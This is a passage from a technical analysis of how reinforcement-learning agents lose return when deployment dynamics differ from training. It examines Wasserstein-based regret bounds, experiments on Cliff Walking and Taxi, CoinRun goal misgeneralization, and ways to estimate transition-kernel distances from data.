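The term with L_Π covers the mismatch between the trained policy and the earlier policies that supplied the recorded states. |A| is the number of actions, and L_Π limits how much a change of policy can alter the expected values by changing which states are visited. This term does not shrink as T grows, so more episodes cannot bring the bound to zero even when training and deployment are identical. This fits the example of the cart that stays idle under the trained policy but wandered under earlier ones.

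ℜ̂_h is the *empirical Rademacher complexity* of the class of value functions at step h. It is the best correlation that any function in the class achieves with random signs (+1 or −1) assigned to the recorded states, averaged over many such assignments. A class that can closely match random signs has high complexity, and averages of its functions over the recorded states are less reliable.

The last term is the ordinary sampling error, which falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of episodes. It assumes rewards between 0 and 1, so that no value exceeds H. Qian and colleagues train for 5,000 episodes, and the shortest safe route in Cliff Walking takes 13 steps. With H = 13, T = 5,000 and δ = 0.05, this term alone is 26.7, although deployment regret with such rewards cannot exceed 13. Bringing the term down to 13 would take more than 21,000 episodes.

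A corollary covers rewards that differ between training and deployment by up to φ at any state and action. This difference adds H(H + 1) · φ to the bound.

### Where the assumptions hold

Qian and colleagues call their assumptions reasonably mild. The one behind L_p is

W1(D†_{h+1}, D_{h+1}) ≤ W1(D†_h, D_h) + L_p · ε,

where D†_h and D_h are the state distributions at step h in deployment and training. The forward recursion from the previous section has K · W1(D†_h, D_h) + ε on the right. If the closed-loop Lipschitz constant K is at most 1, the assumption therefore holds with L_p = 1. If K is above 1, existing differences grow by themselves and the assumption allows no room for that. For the idle cart with K = 1.1 on the tilted track, an episode of 50 steps would need L_p = 97, and a longer one would need more. If only the starting position differs, ε is zero and the assumption says that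 the gap never grows. The real gap grows by 10% per step, so no value of L_p is large enough.

The inequality must hold for every policy in the class, including bad ones. In Cliff Walking, suppose a policy moves down from both (2, 10) and (2, 11). An agent in the first cell falls and returns to the start, while an agent in the second reaches the goal, so one step increases the distance between them from 1 to 11.

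The smoothness assumption is also stronger than it looks. L_s has to bound the slope of Q*_h(s, π) for every policy π in the class, and not just the slope of V*. Suppose the cart's motor has two settings and a policy switches between them at 0.1 m instead of on the mark. The two pushes have different values there, so Q*_h(s, π) jumps and no finite L_s exists, even though V* is perfectly smooth. (The assumption as written covers only the training value functions, but the proof applies it to the deployment ones as well.)

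On a grid every function has a finite Lipschitz constant, but it can be large. Under the rules in Gymnasium's *Cliff Walking* documentation, moving down with 13 steps left is worth −1 from (2, 11) and −112 from the neighbouring cell (2, 10). If the class contains a policy that does both, L_s is at least 111. At 10% noise, where ε is 0.85, the kernel term in Theorem 3 is then at least 31,900, while the worst possible regret over 13 steps is 1,287.

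Qian and colleagues make two further assumptions about the learning algorithm. To obtain the term with L_Π, they require the Kullback–Leibler divergence between successive policies to stay below 4 ln|A|/T² at every state. With four actions and 5,000 episodes, no action's probability may change by more than about 0.03 percentage points from one episode to the next. An agent that nearly always takes its top-rated action exceeds this limit as soon as a different action becomes top-rated. The second assumption is that the recorded states from different episodes are independent, although the agent learns each new policy from earlier episodes.

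### H² or H

The return-gap argument leads to a bound that grows only linearly with the horizon, for a fixed Lipschitz constant. The regret gap is the change in the best achievable return plus the policy's return gap. The backward induction in the proof of Theorem 1 limits the change in the optimal value function to (H − 1) · L · ε, and the bound on the return gap is the same size. Adding the effect of the start gives

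|regret gap| ≤ 2L · W1(p0†, p0) + 2(H − 1) · L · ε.

Here L must hold for both the optimal value function and the policy's own value function. The second requirement is an extra assumption for an arbitrary policy, but not for a policy that is optimal in training, because the two functions are then the same. The result concerns true training regret, so estimating that regret from recorded episodes would require additional statistical terms.

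The cart with the free motor shows the difference in size. The policy a = −0.8s is optimal in training but leaves the cart 0.1 m off the mark at every step on the tilted track. If the class contains only this policy and the best one for deployment, all the value functions have slope 1, and L_p is 1.

| Horizon | Actual regret | Linear bound | Theorem 3 with H(H − 1)/2 | Theorem 3 as stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
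| 10 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 18 | 40 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 19.8 | 1,980 | 4,000 |

The last two columns leave out the intrinsic terms. The bounds in those columns are too large to be useful, since the best possible return is 10 in the first row and 100 in the second.

A more careful proof of Theorem 1 would not remove the extra factor of H, because the extrinsic gap can grow that fast. If the cart's motor can only push right, the idle policy's regret on the tilted track is zero. But the tilt lowers the best achievable return from every visited state, and at each step the extrinsic gap counts the loss over the whole rest of the episode again. The gap is at least 19 for 10 steps and at least 2,512 for 100. In R, these losses cancel because they appear in both the value of a° and the value of the policy's action. Bounding the two values separately prevents this cancellation, as adding absolute values did for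 the delivery robot on wet floors, and here it does so H times.

The start term suffers in the same way. Theorem 3 multiplies W1(p0†, p0) by H, although the start changes only once per episode.

### Experiments on Taxi and Cliff Walking

Qian and colleagues test the predictions that environment shift widens the rational risk gap and that regularisation and domain randomisation each narrow it. Their agent is a Deep Q-Network (DQN), which trains a neural network to estimate Q and takes the action with the highest estimate almost every time. It learns Cliff Walking and Taxi-v3, a 500-state grid in which a taxi picks up a passenger at one of four landmarks and drops them off at another. Both environments are small enough to compute Q* and Q*† exactly, so the gap does not depend on the network's estimates. Each result is an average over five random seeds.

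The shift comes from the random actions in training described earlier, at noise levels of 0%, 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%. Qian and colleagues report a clear positive correlation between the noise level and the rational risk gap in both environments. In Cliff Walking, the kernel distance is proportional to the noise level, so the direction of the correlation agrees with Theorem 1. But noise also changes which states the agent sees and makes the task harder to learn. Both effects change the intrinsic part of the gap, and the experiment does not separate that part from the rest of the gap.

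An additional experiment in the appendix replaces the states visited by the trained policy with those visited by the optimal policy, so the performance difference lemma no longer equates the expected risk with regret. The text reports a negative correlation between the gap and the shift but calls the result consistent with the main experiment. This may be a writing error.

*ℓ2 regularisation* penalises large network weights. The table shows the results, with standard deviations, for five penalty strengths at a noise level of 10%.

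| ℓ2 strength | Gap, Taxi | Gap, Cliff Walking | Return, Cliff Walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.34 ± 22.91 | 206.67 ± 26.50 | −96.34 ± 27.72 |
| 0.001 | 15.07 ± 5.71 | 150.13 ± 18.08 | −43.24 ± 15.60 |
| 0.0001 | 17.24 ± 5.66 | 204.48 ± 24.52 | −41.86 ± 9.41 |
| 0.00001 | 26.95 ± 25.04 | 167.81 ± 12.83 | −41.74 ± 10.03 |
| 0.000001 | 19.31 ± 6.79 | 206.66 ± 46.32 | −41.84 ± 24.97 |
| 0.0000001 | 16.16 ± 5.55 | 162.72 ± 16.84 | −41.18 ± 13.08 |

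The strongest penalty gives the smallest gap in both environments. In Cliff Walking the reduction is about four standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance even though it is the best result from five strengths. In Taxi it is about two. The rest of the table fits the theory less well. If the penalty worked by making the value functions simpler, weaker penalties should have less effect. Instead, the weakest penalty, 10,000 times smaller than the strongest, does almost as well, and two of the strengths in between have almost no effect on Cliff Walking.

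The theory is only loosely linked to regularisation. The Rademacher term concerns the true function Q* combined with the actions of different policies, so a penalty on the network affects it only by limiting which policies the network can represent. Qian and colleagues do not measure the Rademacher complexity. They also test layer normalisation, which rescales the network's internal signals, and weight normalisation, which rescales its weights. Layer normalisation had the stronger effect in Taxi, and weight normalisation did in Cliff Walking.

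The last column shows why the gap is an unreliable measure of quality. At a strength of 0.0001, the return in Cliff Walking improves by 54 points, but the gap hardly changes. Across the settings, the correlation between gap and return ranges from −0.32 to −0.56, which Qian and colleagues call strong, though moderate would be more accurate. A gap can also be small because the policy is equally bad in both environments. They observe that the gap in Cliff Walking starts small, while the agent still keeps falling, which they attribute to short episodes. It rises once the agent avoids the cliff but has not yet found the goal, and falls again only when the agent reaches the goal.

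Domain randomisation reduced the gap in both environments, most clearly in Cliff Walking, but it is less clear what was randomised. In Qian and colleagues' code repository, the example command for training "with domain randomisation" sets the training noise to 0.3. If the experiment used that setting, more noise accompanied a smaller gap there but a larger one in the experiment on environment shift. Theorem 1 predicts only the larger gap, since more noise moves the training kernel further from the noiseless deployment kernel.

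### Rewards outside the assumed range

The theory assumes rewards between 0 and 1, but those in Cliff Walking are −1 and −100. The appendix on the environments describes the rewards only as real numbers and mentions no rescaling, and the negative returns in the table show that at least those figures use the original scale. Adding 100 to every reward and then dividing by 100 would bring the rewards into range, provided the agent keeps collecting a rescaled reward of 1 per step after it reaches the goal. The added constant cancels in every comparison between actions, so the gaps of 206.67 and 150.13 would become 2.07 and 1.50, and the comparisons between agents would not change. Comparing the measured gaps with Theorem 3 requires either rescaling them this way or multiplying the sampling term by 100.

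The random actions in training also change the expected rewards, so the corollary with φ is the right one for this experiment. At 10% noise, φ is about 0.074 on the rescaled rewards, and with 13 steps the extra term is 13.5, which is again more than the largest possible regret.

### Conditions the experiments leave out

Qian and colleagues do not compute W1 for either environment or estimate L_s and L_p, so their results show whether the gap moves in the predicted direction but not whether it stays below the bound. They also do not report or vary the horizon, so the choice between H and H² remains untested. Only the kernel changes between training and deployment. In Cliff Walking, the agent always starts in the same corner, so W1(p0†, p0) and the start term are both zero.

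The noise is also present only in training. W1 is symmetric, so the kernel distance is 0.85 whether the 10% noise is in training or in deployment, but the consequences for the agent are very different. An agent that learns with noise may keep to the top row, a detour that takes 4 extra steps when it is deployed without noise. If the agent instead learns without noise, it has good reason to walk along the edge, and with 10% random actions in deployment about one crossing in four would end in a 100-point fall. Experiments on indoor training, in which agents learn without noise and are then tested with it, cover this second case.

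## Which environment differences matter most

Qian and colleagues varied only the random noise in the agent's actions, so their experiments don't test whether changing the distribution of starting states does more harm than changing the dynamics. The bounds suggest that, for shifts of equal W1 size, a change in the dynamics can cause many times as much loss as a change in the starting states. But this ranking describes the worst case, and it may not hold if the shift affects only states the policy never visits, or changes the state in a direction that has no effect on reward.

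### Equal shifts in the start and in the kernel

Take an episode of 50 steps, a reward with Lipschitz constant 1 and a policy with closed-loop Lipschitz constant K. Suppose the starting state moves by 1 m. After t transitions the gap between deployment and training is at most K^t metres, so the lost reward is at most

S_50 = 1 + K + K² + … + K^49.

A kernel shift of 1 m adds a new gap of that size at each of the 49 transitions. The gap from the first transition can reduce the reward at the 49 remaining steps, the next one at 48 steps, and so on. The total is therefore at most

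S_49 + S_48 + … + S_1,

which equals (50 − S_50)/(1 − K) when K is not 1.

| K | Cost of the initial shift | Cost of the kernel shift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.0 | (50 − 5.0)/0.2 = 225 | 45 |
| 1 | 50 | 49 + 48 + … + 1 = 1,225 | 24.5 |
| 1.1 | 1,163.9 | (1,163.9 − 50)/0.1 = 11,139 | 9.6 |

At K = 0.8, the initial gap has almost vanished after 20 steps, while the kernel shift adds new error at every step. At K = 1.1, errors grow over time and the initial error has the longest to grow, so the ratio is smaller. At this K, it never exceeds 10, however long the episode.

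The idle cart reaches these limits at K = 0.8. A tilt of 0.1 m per step causes a loss of 22.5 over 50 steps, and a start 0.1 m off the mark causes a loss of 0.5, a ratio of 45. Theorem 1 of Qian and colleagues would put the ratio at 100 for this horizon, with L_p = 1. With discounting and no fixed horizon, the ratio is γ/(1 − γ) for every K at which the bound is finite, or 19 at γ = 0.95, because every displacement is then followed by the same infinite horizon.

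In the table, an initial shift at K = 1.1 also causes five times as much loss as a kernel shift at K = 0.8. An engineer who knows only that the initial distribution has changed, and not how the policy handles errors, therefore has little reason to assume the loss will be small.

### Metres and metres per step

Comparing an initial shift with a kernel shift of equal size is rarely realistic, because an initial shift is a distance, a kernel shift is a distance per step, and the length of a step is a design choice. If the idle cart's controller runs twice as fast, the same period has 100 steps, K per step is √0.8 ≈ 0.894, and the tilt moves the cart by only 0.053 m per step. Halving the reward per step keeps the rewards comparable.

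| | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel distance of the tilt | 0.1 m | 0.053 m |
| Ratio for equal W1 | 45 | 90.5 |
| Loss from the tilt | 22.5 | 22.6 |
| Loss from a start 0.1 m off | 0.50 | 0.47 |

The ratio has doubled, but the losses have hardly changed. It is better to compare shifts that are likely to occur. For an idle cart over 50 steps, starting 4.5 m off the mark causes as much loss as the tilt. Someone could easily put a cart down that far off, and a track that moves it 10 cm further at every step might be easy to notice and correct.

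Halving the time step halves ε only when the shift is a steady drift. If the environments differ in the strength of independent random jolts, halving the time step reduces the jolts' standard deviation, and therefore ε, by only a factor of √2. The number of steps doubles, so the bound on the total loss rises by about 40% even though the physics is the same. For noisy systems with fast controllers, a large bound can therefore be partly due to the short time step.

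### Where the shift occurs

A return gap can only arise in states that the policy visits. Dann and colleagues use this to replace the largest W1 with an average over visited states, as in the bound derived earlier. But that average depends on the policy, and the simulator has to be ready before the policy is trained in it.

One of their solutions is to collect data broadly and pay for the mismatch. Let d_π(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, and let d_data(s, a) be the share of recorded transitions that start there. If d_π is at most κ times d_data everywhere, for every policy of interest, then

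|J − J†| ≤ γ · L_V · κ · (average W1 over the data).

The *coverage constant* κ is the price of not knowing the policy, and it also contains the horizon. The visits add up to 1/(1 − γ) while the shares add up to 1, so κ is at least 20 at γ = 0.95, even for data from the very policy in question. (As stated, the result requires only the expected next value to be smooth, but the proof needs a Lipschitz constant for the value function itself.)

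The cart that closes 30% of its distance to the mark instead of 20% shows how large κ can get. Suppose the recorded transitions are spread evenly over 100 cells of 10 cm each. An idle cart that starts on the mark spends all its discounted time, which totals 20 steps, in a single cell with 1% of the data, so κ is at least 2,000. The average W1 over the track is 0.25 m, and the bound is about 1,980, although the actual loss is zero. With data from the idle cart, the average W1 and the bound would both be zero.

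The other solution is to train a policy to maximize its accumulated one-step error in the Error-MDP described earlier. Its total is an upper bound for every policy in the class, including those not yet trained.

Suppose the engineer knows only that the final policy will apply some constant push of at most 0.4 in either direction. Starting from the mark, the policy that accumulates the most error pushes at full strength all the time. In deployment the cart approaches 1.33 m, where the one-step error is 0.133 m, and the discounted errors add up to 2.27. The bound for all constant pushes is therefore

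0.95 × 4.17 × 2.27 = 8.98.

That is exactly the return gap of the full push, which earns −31.67 in training and −22.69 in deployment. The largest W1 on the track is 0.5 m, at the two ends, 5 m either side of the mark. Using that W1 with the same value slope would give 39.6, which is higher because it includes positions that none of these policies reaches.

A low average error can also hide a serious one. In one experiment by Dann and colleagues, an agent has to cross a plane divided by a wall with a narrow gap, and a strong wind in and near the gap pushes it downward. Every successful route passes through the gap, but data from a random policy rarely covers it, so a simulator could predict most recorded transitions well and still get the wind wrong. Their algorithm estimates where the simulator is wrong, collects more data there and retrains it. The first rounds concentrated on the area in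 front of the gap, and the final simulator reproduced the wind.

They then tested the method on five simulated control tasks, where the initial data contained few transitions from regions with abrupt dynamics, such as ground contact and joint limits. In those regions, a standard model's prediction error was 1.55 to 2.20 times as large as the new method's. On the pendulum, the new method reduced the error in those regions from 0.178 to 0.081 but raised the average error over the whole state space from 0.055 to 0.076. The standard model trained only on the initial data, while the new method could request more data from those regions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the training objective and how much from the extra data.

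A further test is more relevant to lost return. Each method had a million steps in the real environment (itself a physics simulation) to learn a simulator. Dann and colleagues then trained a new policy inside each simulator and measured its return in the real environment. Policies trained with the error-seeking method came close to the best possible return on all four tasks, while those trained with a baseline that collected data by maximising reward failed on three (cart-pole swing-up, pendulum and reacher). The methods also differed in how they fitted the simulator, so the result supports the combination of data collection and fitting rather than the data collection alone.

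### Which way the shift pushes

Even in a state that the policy visits often, a large displacement can be harmless if the value is the same at both ends. The *value-weighted discrepancy* takes this into account. For a value function V it is

d_V(p†, p) = sup over s and a of |E_{p†}[V(s′)] − E_p[V(s′)]|.

Zhou and colleagues define it for any function in place of V. By duality,

d_V(p†, p) ≤ L_V · ε.

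The two sides are equal only if, in the worst state, the shift moves probability down the steepest slope of V.

In a two-dimensional example, the track becomes a floor shaped like a shallow bowl. An idle cart at (x, y) rolls to (0.8x, 0.8y) in one step, and the reward is −|x|, the negative of the cart's distance from a line painted along the y-axis. The cart starts at the centre, and the discount factor γ is 0.95. The value function is −4.17|x|, so it falls steeply as the cart moves away from the line but doesn't change as the cart moves parallel to it. The floor tilts in deployment.

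| Tilt per step | W1 | d_V | Wasserstein bound | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m across the line | 0.1 | 0.417 | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 0.1 m at 60° to that direction | 0.1 | 0.208 | 7.92 | 3.96 |
| 0.1 m along the line | 0.1 | 0 | 7.92 | 0 |
| 1 m along the line | 1 | 0 | 79.2 | 0 |

The last tilt has ten times the W1 of the first and moves the cart towards a point 5 m from the centre, but it causes no loss. Replacing L_V · ε with d_V in the discounted bound gives the actual loss in every row.

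The effects of a shift can also cancel out. Suppose the idle cart on the original track starts 5 m to the left of the mark, and random jolts of 0.1 m to either side replace the tilt. W1 is still 0.1. Over ten steps the cart never reaches the mark, so it stays where the value function is a straight line, and a jolt to the left lowers the return by as much as a jolt to the right raises it. The expected return therefore doesn't change, whereas the tilt raised it by 2.77. Near the mark, the same jolts would lower the expected return, because every displacement from the mark lowers the reward.

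The zeros in the table hold only for this reward. The tilt along the line causes a loss if the operator later rewards the cart for staying near the centre of the bowl, or if there is a ledge 3 m along the line, even though the cart never went near it in training. The W1 bound would have indicated a possible loss in both cases. It is pessimistic for a single task because it covers every task whose value function is no steeper than L_V.

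Dann and colleagues give the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts observations badly, but every policy earns the same return in it as in the real environment. They conclude that simulators should match returns, not appearances. The example also exposes a weakness in their Error-MDP. Because W1 counts the missing static as an error, the error-seeking policy is rewarded for staying in front of the television, where it collects data that cannot improve any policy. The bound on the return gap remains valid, but a high score in the Error-MDP does not imply a large gap. Using the value-weighted discrepancy as the reward would fix this, but it requires knowing the value function.

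### When value-aware training reduces to Wasserstein

Farahmand and colleagues proposed a related idea for learned models in 2017. Their *value-aware model learning* penalises a model for errors in the expected next value instead of errors in the next state. Since the value function is unknown while the model is still learning, the loss takes the worst case over a class F of possible value functions:

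loss(s, a) = sup over v in F of |E_p[v(s′)] − E_p̂[v(s′)]|²,

where p̂ is the learned model. This looks like an alternative to Wasserstein training, but Asadi, Cater and colleagues (2018), in *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove that under certain conditions the two have the same minimiser.

They take the earlier formula for the slope of a value function, C = L_r/(1 − γK), with K for a fixed action, and let F contain every function with a Lipschitz constant of at most C. Dividing each function by C turns the supremum into the dual formula for W1, so that

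loss(s, a) = (C · W1(p(· | s, a), p̂(· | s, a)))².

The equivalence requires the whole Lipschitz class and γK < 1, since C is otherwise undefined. Asadi and colleagues justify using the whole class by noting that it is easy to design an environment and a policy that produce a desired Lipschitz value function. But for a given environment and reward, most functions in the class are not the value function of any policy. On the bowl-shaped floor with the 1 m tilt along the line, the loss is 4.17² = 17.4, while the squared error in the actual expected value is zero.

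The result therefore has little bearing on a value-aware loss that uses a single known value function. An engineer with a good estimate of V can still benefit from that loss, because it lets the model ignore shifts in directions where V is flat. Without a good estimate, worst-case value-aware training over this class has no advantage over minimising W1.

### CoinRun and the persistence of a starting layout

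A changed start can be a serious problem, despite its low rank among differences of equal size. A well-known example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, then moved it to random accessible places. The rules of movement stayed the same, so only the starting layout changed.

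The agents generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They could still jump over obstacles and avoid enemies, but behaved as if the aim were to move right, which had earned the same reward in training. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization* and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent does nothing sensible. Another agent, trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner of a maze, went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere.

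In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end collected it in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, since a coin often lies on the way. According to the paper, the difference of 3.63 points plausibly came from skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. The agent's regret would be at most 41 percentage points even if some policy could collect every coin, but nearly all of its success was accidental.

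The bounds allow for a loss like this because a displaced coin stays displaced for the whole episode, whereas a cart's starting error shrinks by a fifth at every step. K is at least 1 for the coin's part of the state, and in the earlier table the loss from an initial shift is ten times as large at K = 1 as at K = 0.8. One could also treat the coin's position as a fixed parameter of the environment, like a robot's mass, and count the change under the kernel, so how long a difference persists matters more than which term of the bound contains it.

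The policy's value function is steep as well. An agent that ignores the coin earns 10 points if the coin is on its path and may earn nothing if the coin is one cell higher, so L_V can be as large as 10 per cell. Moving the coin one cell would make little difference to the score of an agent that had learned to seek it. W1 between the starting layouts is the same for both agents, so an engineer can't use it to tell which one they have trained.

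A little variety in training can have a large effect. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents collected it far more often in the test levels. In the replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coin's positions evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to collect coins elsewhere too, even though most test positions were outside the training range. In the maze, however, the agent relied on location until the region containing the cheese was quite large.

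### Later work on misgeneralised goals

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the older CoinRun result. It studies layouts in which the true goal and a substitute, such as "go to the corner", call for different behaviour. Let α be the share of such layouts in training and β their share in deployment, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the training algorithm may stop at any policy whose average return is within τ of the best. If α is at most τ, one such policy pursues the substitute perfectly and has a deployment regret of more than βC, where C is the regret that pursuing the substitute can cause in each of these layouts.

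For example, suppose the two goals differ in 1% of training layouts and in all deployment layouts, with C = 0.5. An algorithm that stops within 0.01 of the best return may then produce a policy that loses more than half of the maximum possible return in deployment. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. Whether training produces it depends on which behaviour the network learns more easily, so the theorem doesn't predict that 2% would be enough in CoinRun.

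Abdel Sadek and colleagues' second theorem concerns training that minimises the largest regret over all available layouts. If a policy's largest regret is within τ of the minimum, its deployment regret is at most τ for any mixture of those layouts. An adversary that looks for high regret would keep moving the cheese as long as the agent ignored it. The guarantee holds only if the trainer can produce such layouts and reward the agent correctly in them. In their grid-world experiments, ordinary domain randomisation produced misgeneralised goals. Current regret-based methods were more robust but still failed in some cases.

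Other recent work tries to detect the problem before deployment. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies as decision trees, which a person can read. In a grid world where the goal and the lava never moved during training, reading the tree showed that the agent had not learned the general task. As expected, the agent got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. By the definition of Langosco and colleagues, this is closer to a failure of capability, since the agent did not competently pursue anything else, but it is another large loss from a changed layout alone. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to predict an agent's behaviour in new situations from its training history, using a few hidden variables that change during training. It uses a deliberately simple setting, so its relevance to larger agents is still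 uncertain.

### Friction, mass, latency and motor strength

Physical parameters such as friction and mass are part of the transition kernel, but the same percentage error can shift the next state by very different amounts. The table compares several changes for a cart that starts 1 m from the mark, with γ = 0.95 and reward −|s|. The two policies are a = −0.8s, which reaches the mark in one step in training, and idling.

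| Change in deployment | Displacement at each step | Loss with a = −0.8s | Loss when idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start 0.1 m further out | none | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Track tilted | 0.1 m | 1.90 | 7.92 |
| More friction, so the cart rolls back by 10% of its distance instead of 20% | 0.1 × distance from the mark | 0.10 | 2.73 |
| Motor 10% weaker | 0.1 × size of the push | 0.08 | 0 |
| Push arrives one step late | difference between successive pushes | 4.0 | 0 |

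The active policy soon brings the cart close to the mark, where the friction and motor errors almost vanish. A heavier cart would behave much like one with a weaker motor, because each push would move it less. The tilt does more harm because it displaces the cart even when it is on the mark.

Latency is the worst change for the active policy and has no effect on the idle one. Each push arrives after the cart has moved, so the cart overshoots, and its swings shrink by only about 11% per step. A stronger controller can become unstable. With a = −1.1s, K is 0.3 without delay, but a one-step delay makes the swings grow by about 5% per step. Describing the delay as a change of kernel requires adding the previous push to the state, since the next position now depends on it.

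These figures are for one cart and do not rank physical parameters in general. The measurements on real and simulated robots described at the beginning suggest that the ranking depends on circumstances for robots too. In simulation, a 15 kg load reduced the success rate of Dai and colleagues' two-legged robot by at least 94 percentage points, and low friction reduced it by at least 45. This does not show that mass matters more than friction, because the load was five times the training maximum, while the friction coefficient of 0.25 was less than 40% below the training minimum of 0.4. Comparing the two parameters would require converting both changes into displacements of the next state.

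Their results do agree with the bounds on two points. Both changes act at every step on the ground, and both can push a walking robot across the boundary between standing and falling, where the value function is steepest. The same changes no longer made the robot fall when it used a policy that shuffled on its knees, which also supports the idea that the policy determines the sensitivity.

In the manipulation experiments, where the environments differed seems to have mattered most. The lighter bin in *SO-101 Bench* made a difference only when the robot arm touched it, and the mismatched pushes that Shcherba and colleagues observed did the most harm when the policy pivoted the cube on a corner. An average error over all arm positions would give little weight to either situation.

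## Estimating the distance from data, and whether it predicts loss

To use any of these bounds, an engineer needs a value for the distance between the two environments. The distance for the cart came from formulas, but no formula describes the difference between a robot and its simulator, so the engineer has to estimate W1 from observed transitions.

### Two simulators in the same state

The distance is easiest to estimate when the engineer has two simulators that she can set to any state. She puts both in state s, applies action a to each and compares the next states. If the dynamics are deterministic, each next-state distribution is a single point, and W1 between two points is the distance between them, as Zhu and colleagues note. One trial on the level track and one on the tilted track give a distance of 0.1 m.

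With random dynamics, she draws many next states from each simulator and computes W1 between the two samples. When the states lie on a line, she can do this by sorting both samples, pairing values of the same rank, and averaging the gaps. This estimate is too high on average, because two finite samples differ even when they come from the same distribution. For example, if two identical carts have landing positions with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 m, 100 samples from each give an estimated W1 of about 0.018 m, although the true value is zero.

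Two simulators can avoid this problem by using the same random numbers. The noise is then identical in each pair of landings, and on the tilted track every pair differs by exactly 0.1 m. This pairing is a coupling, so the expected distance between paired landings is never below W1, and the number of state dimensions doesn't affect how quickly the average over sampled pairs converges. The method doesn't work with a physical robot, because its noise can't be set to match a simulator's.

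The estimate also depends on which states and actions are sampled, because the kernel distance ε is the largest W1 over all of them and a sample can easily miss the maximum. In Cliff Walking, only one of the 148 combinations of cell and action reaches the maximum, so 15 combinations drawn at random include it about one time in ten. An average over sampled combinations is easier to estimate, but a bound that uses it must include the coverage constant.

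### Transitions logged in the real environment

The engineer can usually reset the simulator but not the real system, for which she has a log of states, actions and next states. She can put the simulator in each logged state, apply the logged action and measure the distance from its next state to the recorded one. This works well if both environments are nearly deterministic. But if both are noisy, it compares two independent draws. Even for the identical carts with 0.1 m of noise, the average distance is 0.11 m, which is more than the whole effect of the tilt.

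More draws from the same real state would solve the problem, but a continuous state almost never occurs twice. The engineer therefore has to borrow from neighbouring states by fitting a model p̂† to the log. The triangle inequality gives

W1(p†, p) ≤ W1(p†, p̂†) + W1(p̂†, p)

for each state and action. She can calculate the last term by resetting two programs. The term before it is the fitted model's own error, which tends to be largest where the log has few transitions. If she reports only the last term, she may conclude that the environments agree in a region where the fitted model is simply guessing.

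### Solving the transport problem

In more than one dimension, sorting no longer finds the best plan. Zhu and colleagues describe several alternatives. A linear programme finds the exact plan between two samples of N points, but its running time grows roughly as N³ log N, so doubling N makes the computation take more than eight times as long. *Sinkhorn iterations* solve a smoothed version of the problem, and each iteration takes time proportional to N². With smoothing, the transport cost from a distribution to itself is generally not zero. Subtracting half of each distribution's smoothed transport cost to itself corrects this error, but the corrected quantity is no longer a metric.

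A faster option, the *sliced* Wasserstein distance, projects both samples onto random lines, solves the easy one-dimensional problem on each line and averages the results. Projection shortens distances, so if every point moves 1 m in the same direction in a ten-dimensional space, W1 is 1 m but the sliced distance is about 0.26 m. The sliced distance can still show whether one shift is larger than another, but putting it directly into a bound on lost return would make the bound too low.

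Training a neural network as the function f in the dual formula has a similar weakness. The formula requires the best possible f, so a suboptimal network gives too small a distance. The engineer also has to keep the network's Lipschitz constant at or below 1, since a steeper function would raise the estimate.

### Why W1 needs so much data

Faster computation doesn't remove the statistical problem. Suppose the engineer has n samples of a next state that is uniformly distributed over a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and the distance between two points is their largest difference in any coordinate. The points within a distance r of one sample fill at most a cube with side 2r and volume (2r)^10, so the probability that the next state lies within r of at least one of the n samples is at most n(2r)^10.

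If r is set so that this share is one half, the other half of the probability lies more than r from every sample. Turning the true distribution into the sample means moving that half at least r, so W1 is at least r/2. This lower bound is 0.117 with 1,000 samples and still 0.059 with a million.

The same argument in d dimensions gives an error of at least a constant times n^(−1/d). For bounded distributions in more than two dimensions, the error is known to shrink at this rate. Halving it therefore takes 8 times the data in three dimensions, 64 times in six and 1,024 times in ten.

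The relevant dimension can be smaller than the length of the state vector. For example, a robot may have ten joint angles, while the only source of randomness is the strength of a gust of wind. The possible next states from a fixed state and action then lie along a curve, and the error for that state shrinks as 1/√n. But this helps only if the engineer can return to the same state to collect more samples. If she has only a log, the data must also cover all ten dimensions of starting states.

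### One value function instead of all Lipschitz functions

The value-weighted discrepancy, which compares the kernels through one value function, is much easier to estimate. For a fixed function f, the error is the difference between the average over n samples and the true average, and it shrinks as 1/√n in any number of dimensions. In the ten-dimensional cube, for example, f could be the first coordinate.

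| Samples | Error in W1, at least | Typical error for the first coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.117 | 0.009 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.059 | 0.0003 |

W1 does worse because it allows the function to depend on the sample. One such function is the distance to the nearest sample point. It has slope 1 and is zero at every sample point, so its sample average is zero. With 1,000 sample points, however, its true average in the cube is at least 0.117. A value function is extremely unlikely to look like that.

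Zhou and colleagues use this advantage to study how much data a learned model needs before its optimal policy does well in the real environment. For simplicity, they assume finitely many actions. They divide the state space into cells and count how often each action leads from one cell to another. Solving the resulting finite problem gives one action for each cell. The data can come from a simulator or from one long run in which the agent chooses actions at random, regardless of the state.

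Two errors contribute to the regret. One arises because every state in a cell receives the same treatment, however much data there is. If no cell is more than δ across, Zhou and colleagues limit the regret from this source to

2 · L_r · δ / ((1 − γ)²(1 − γK)),

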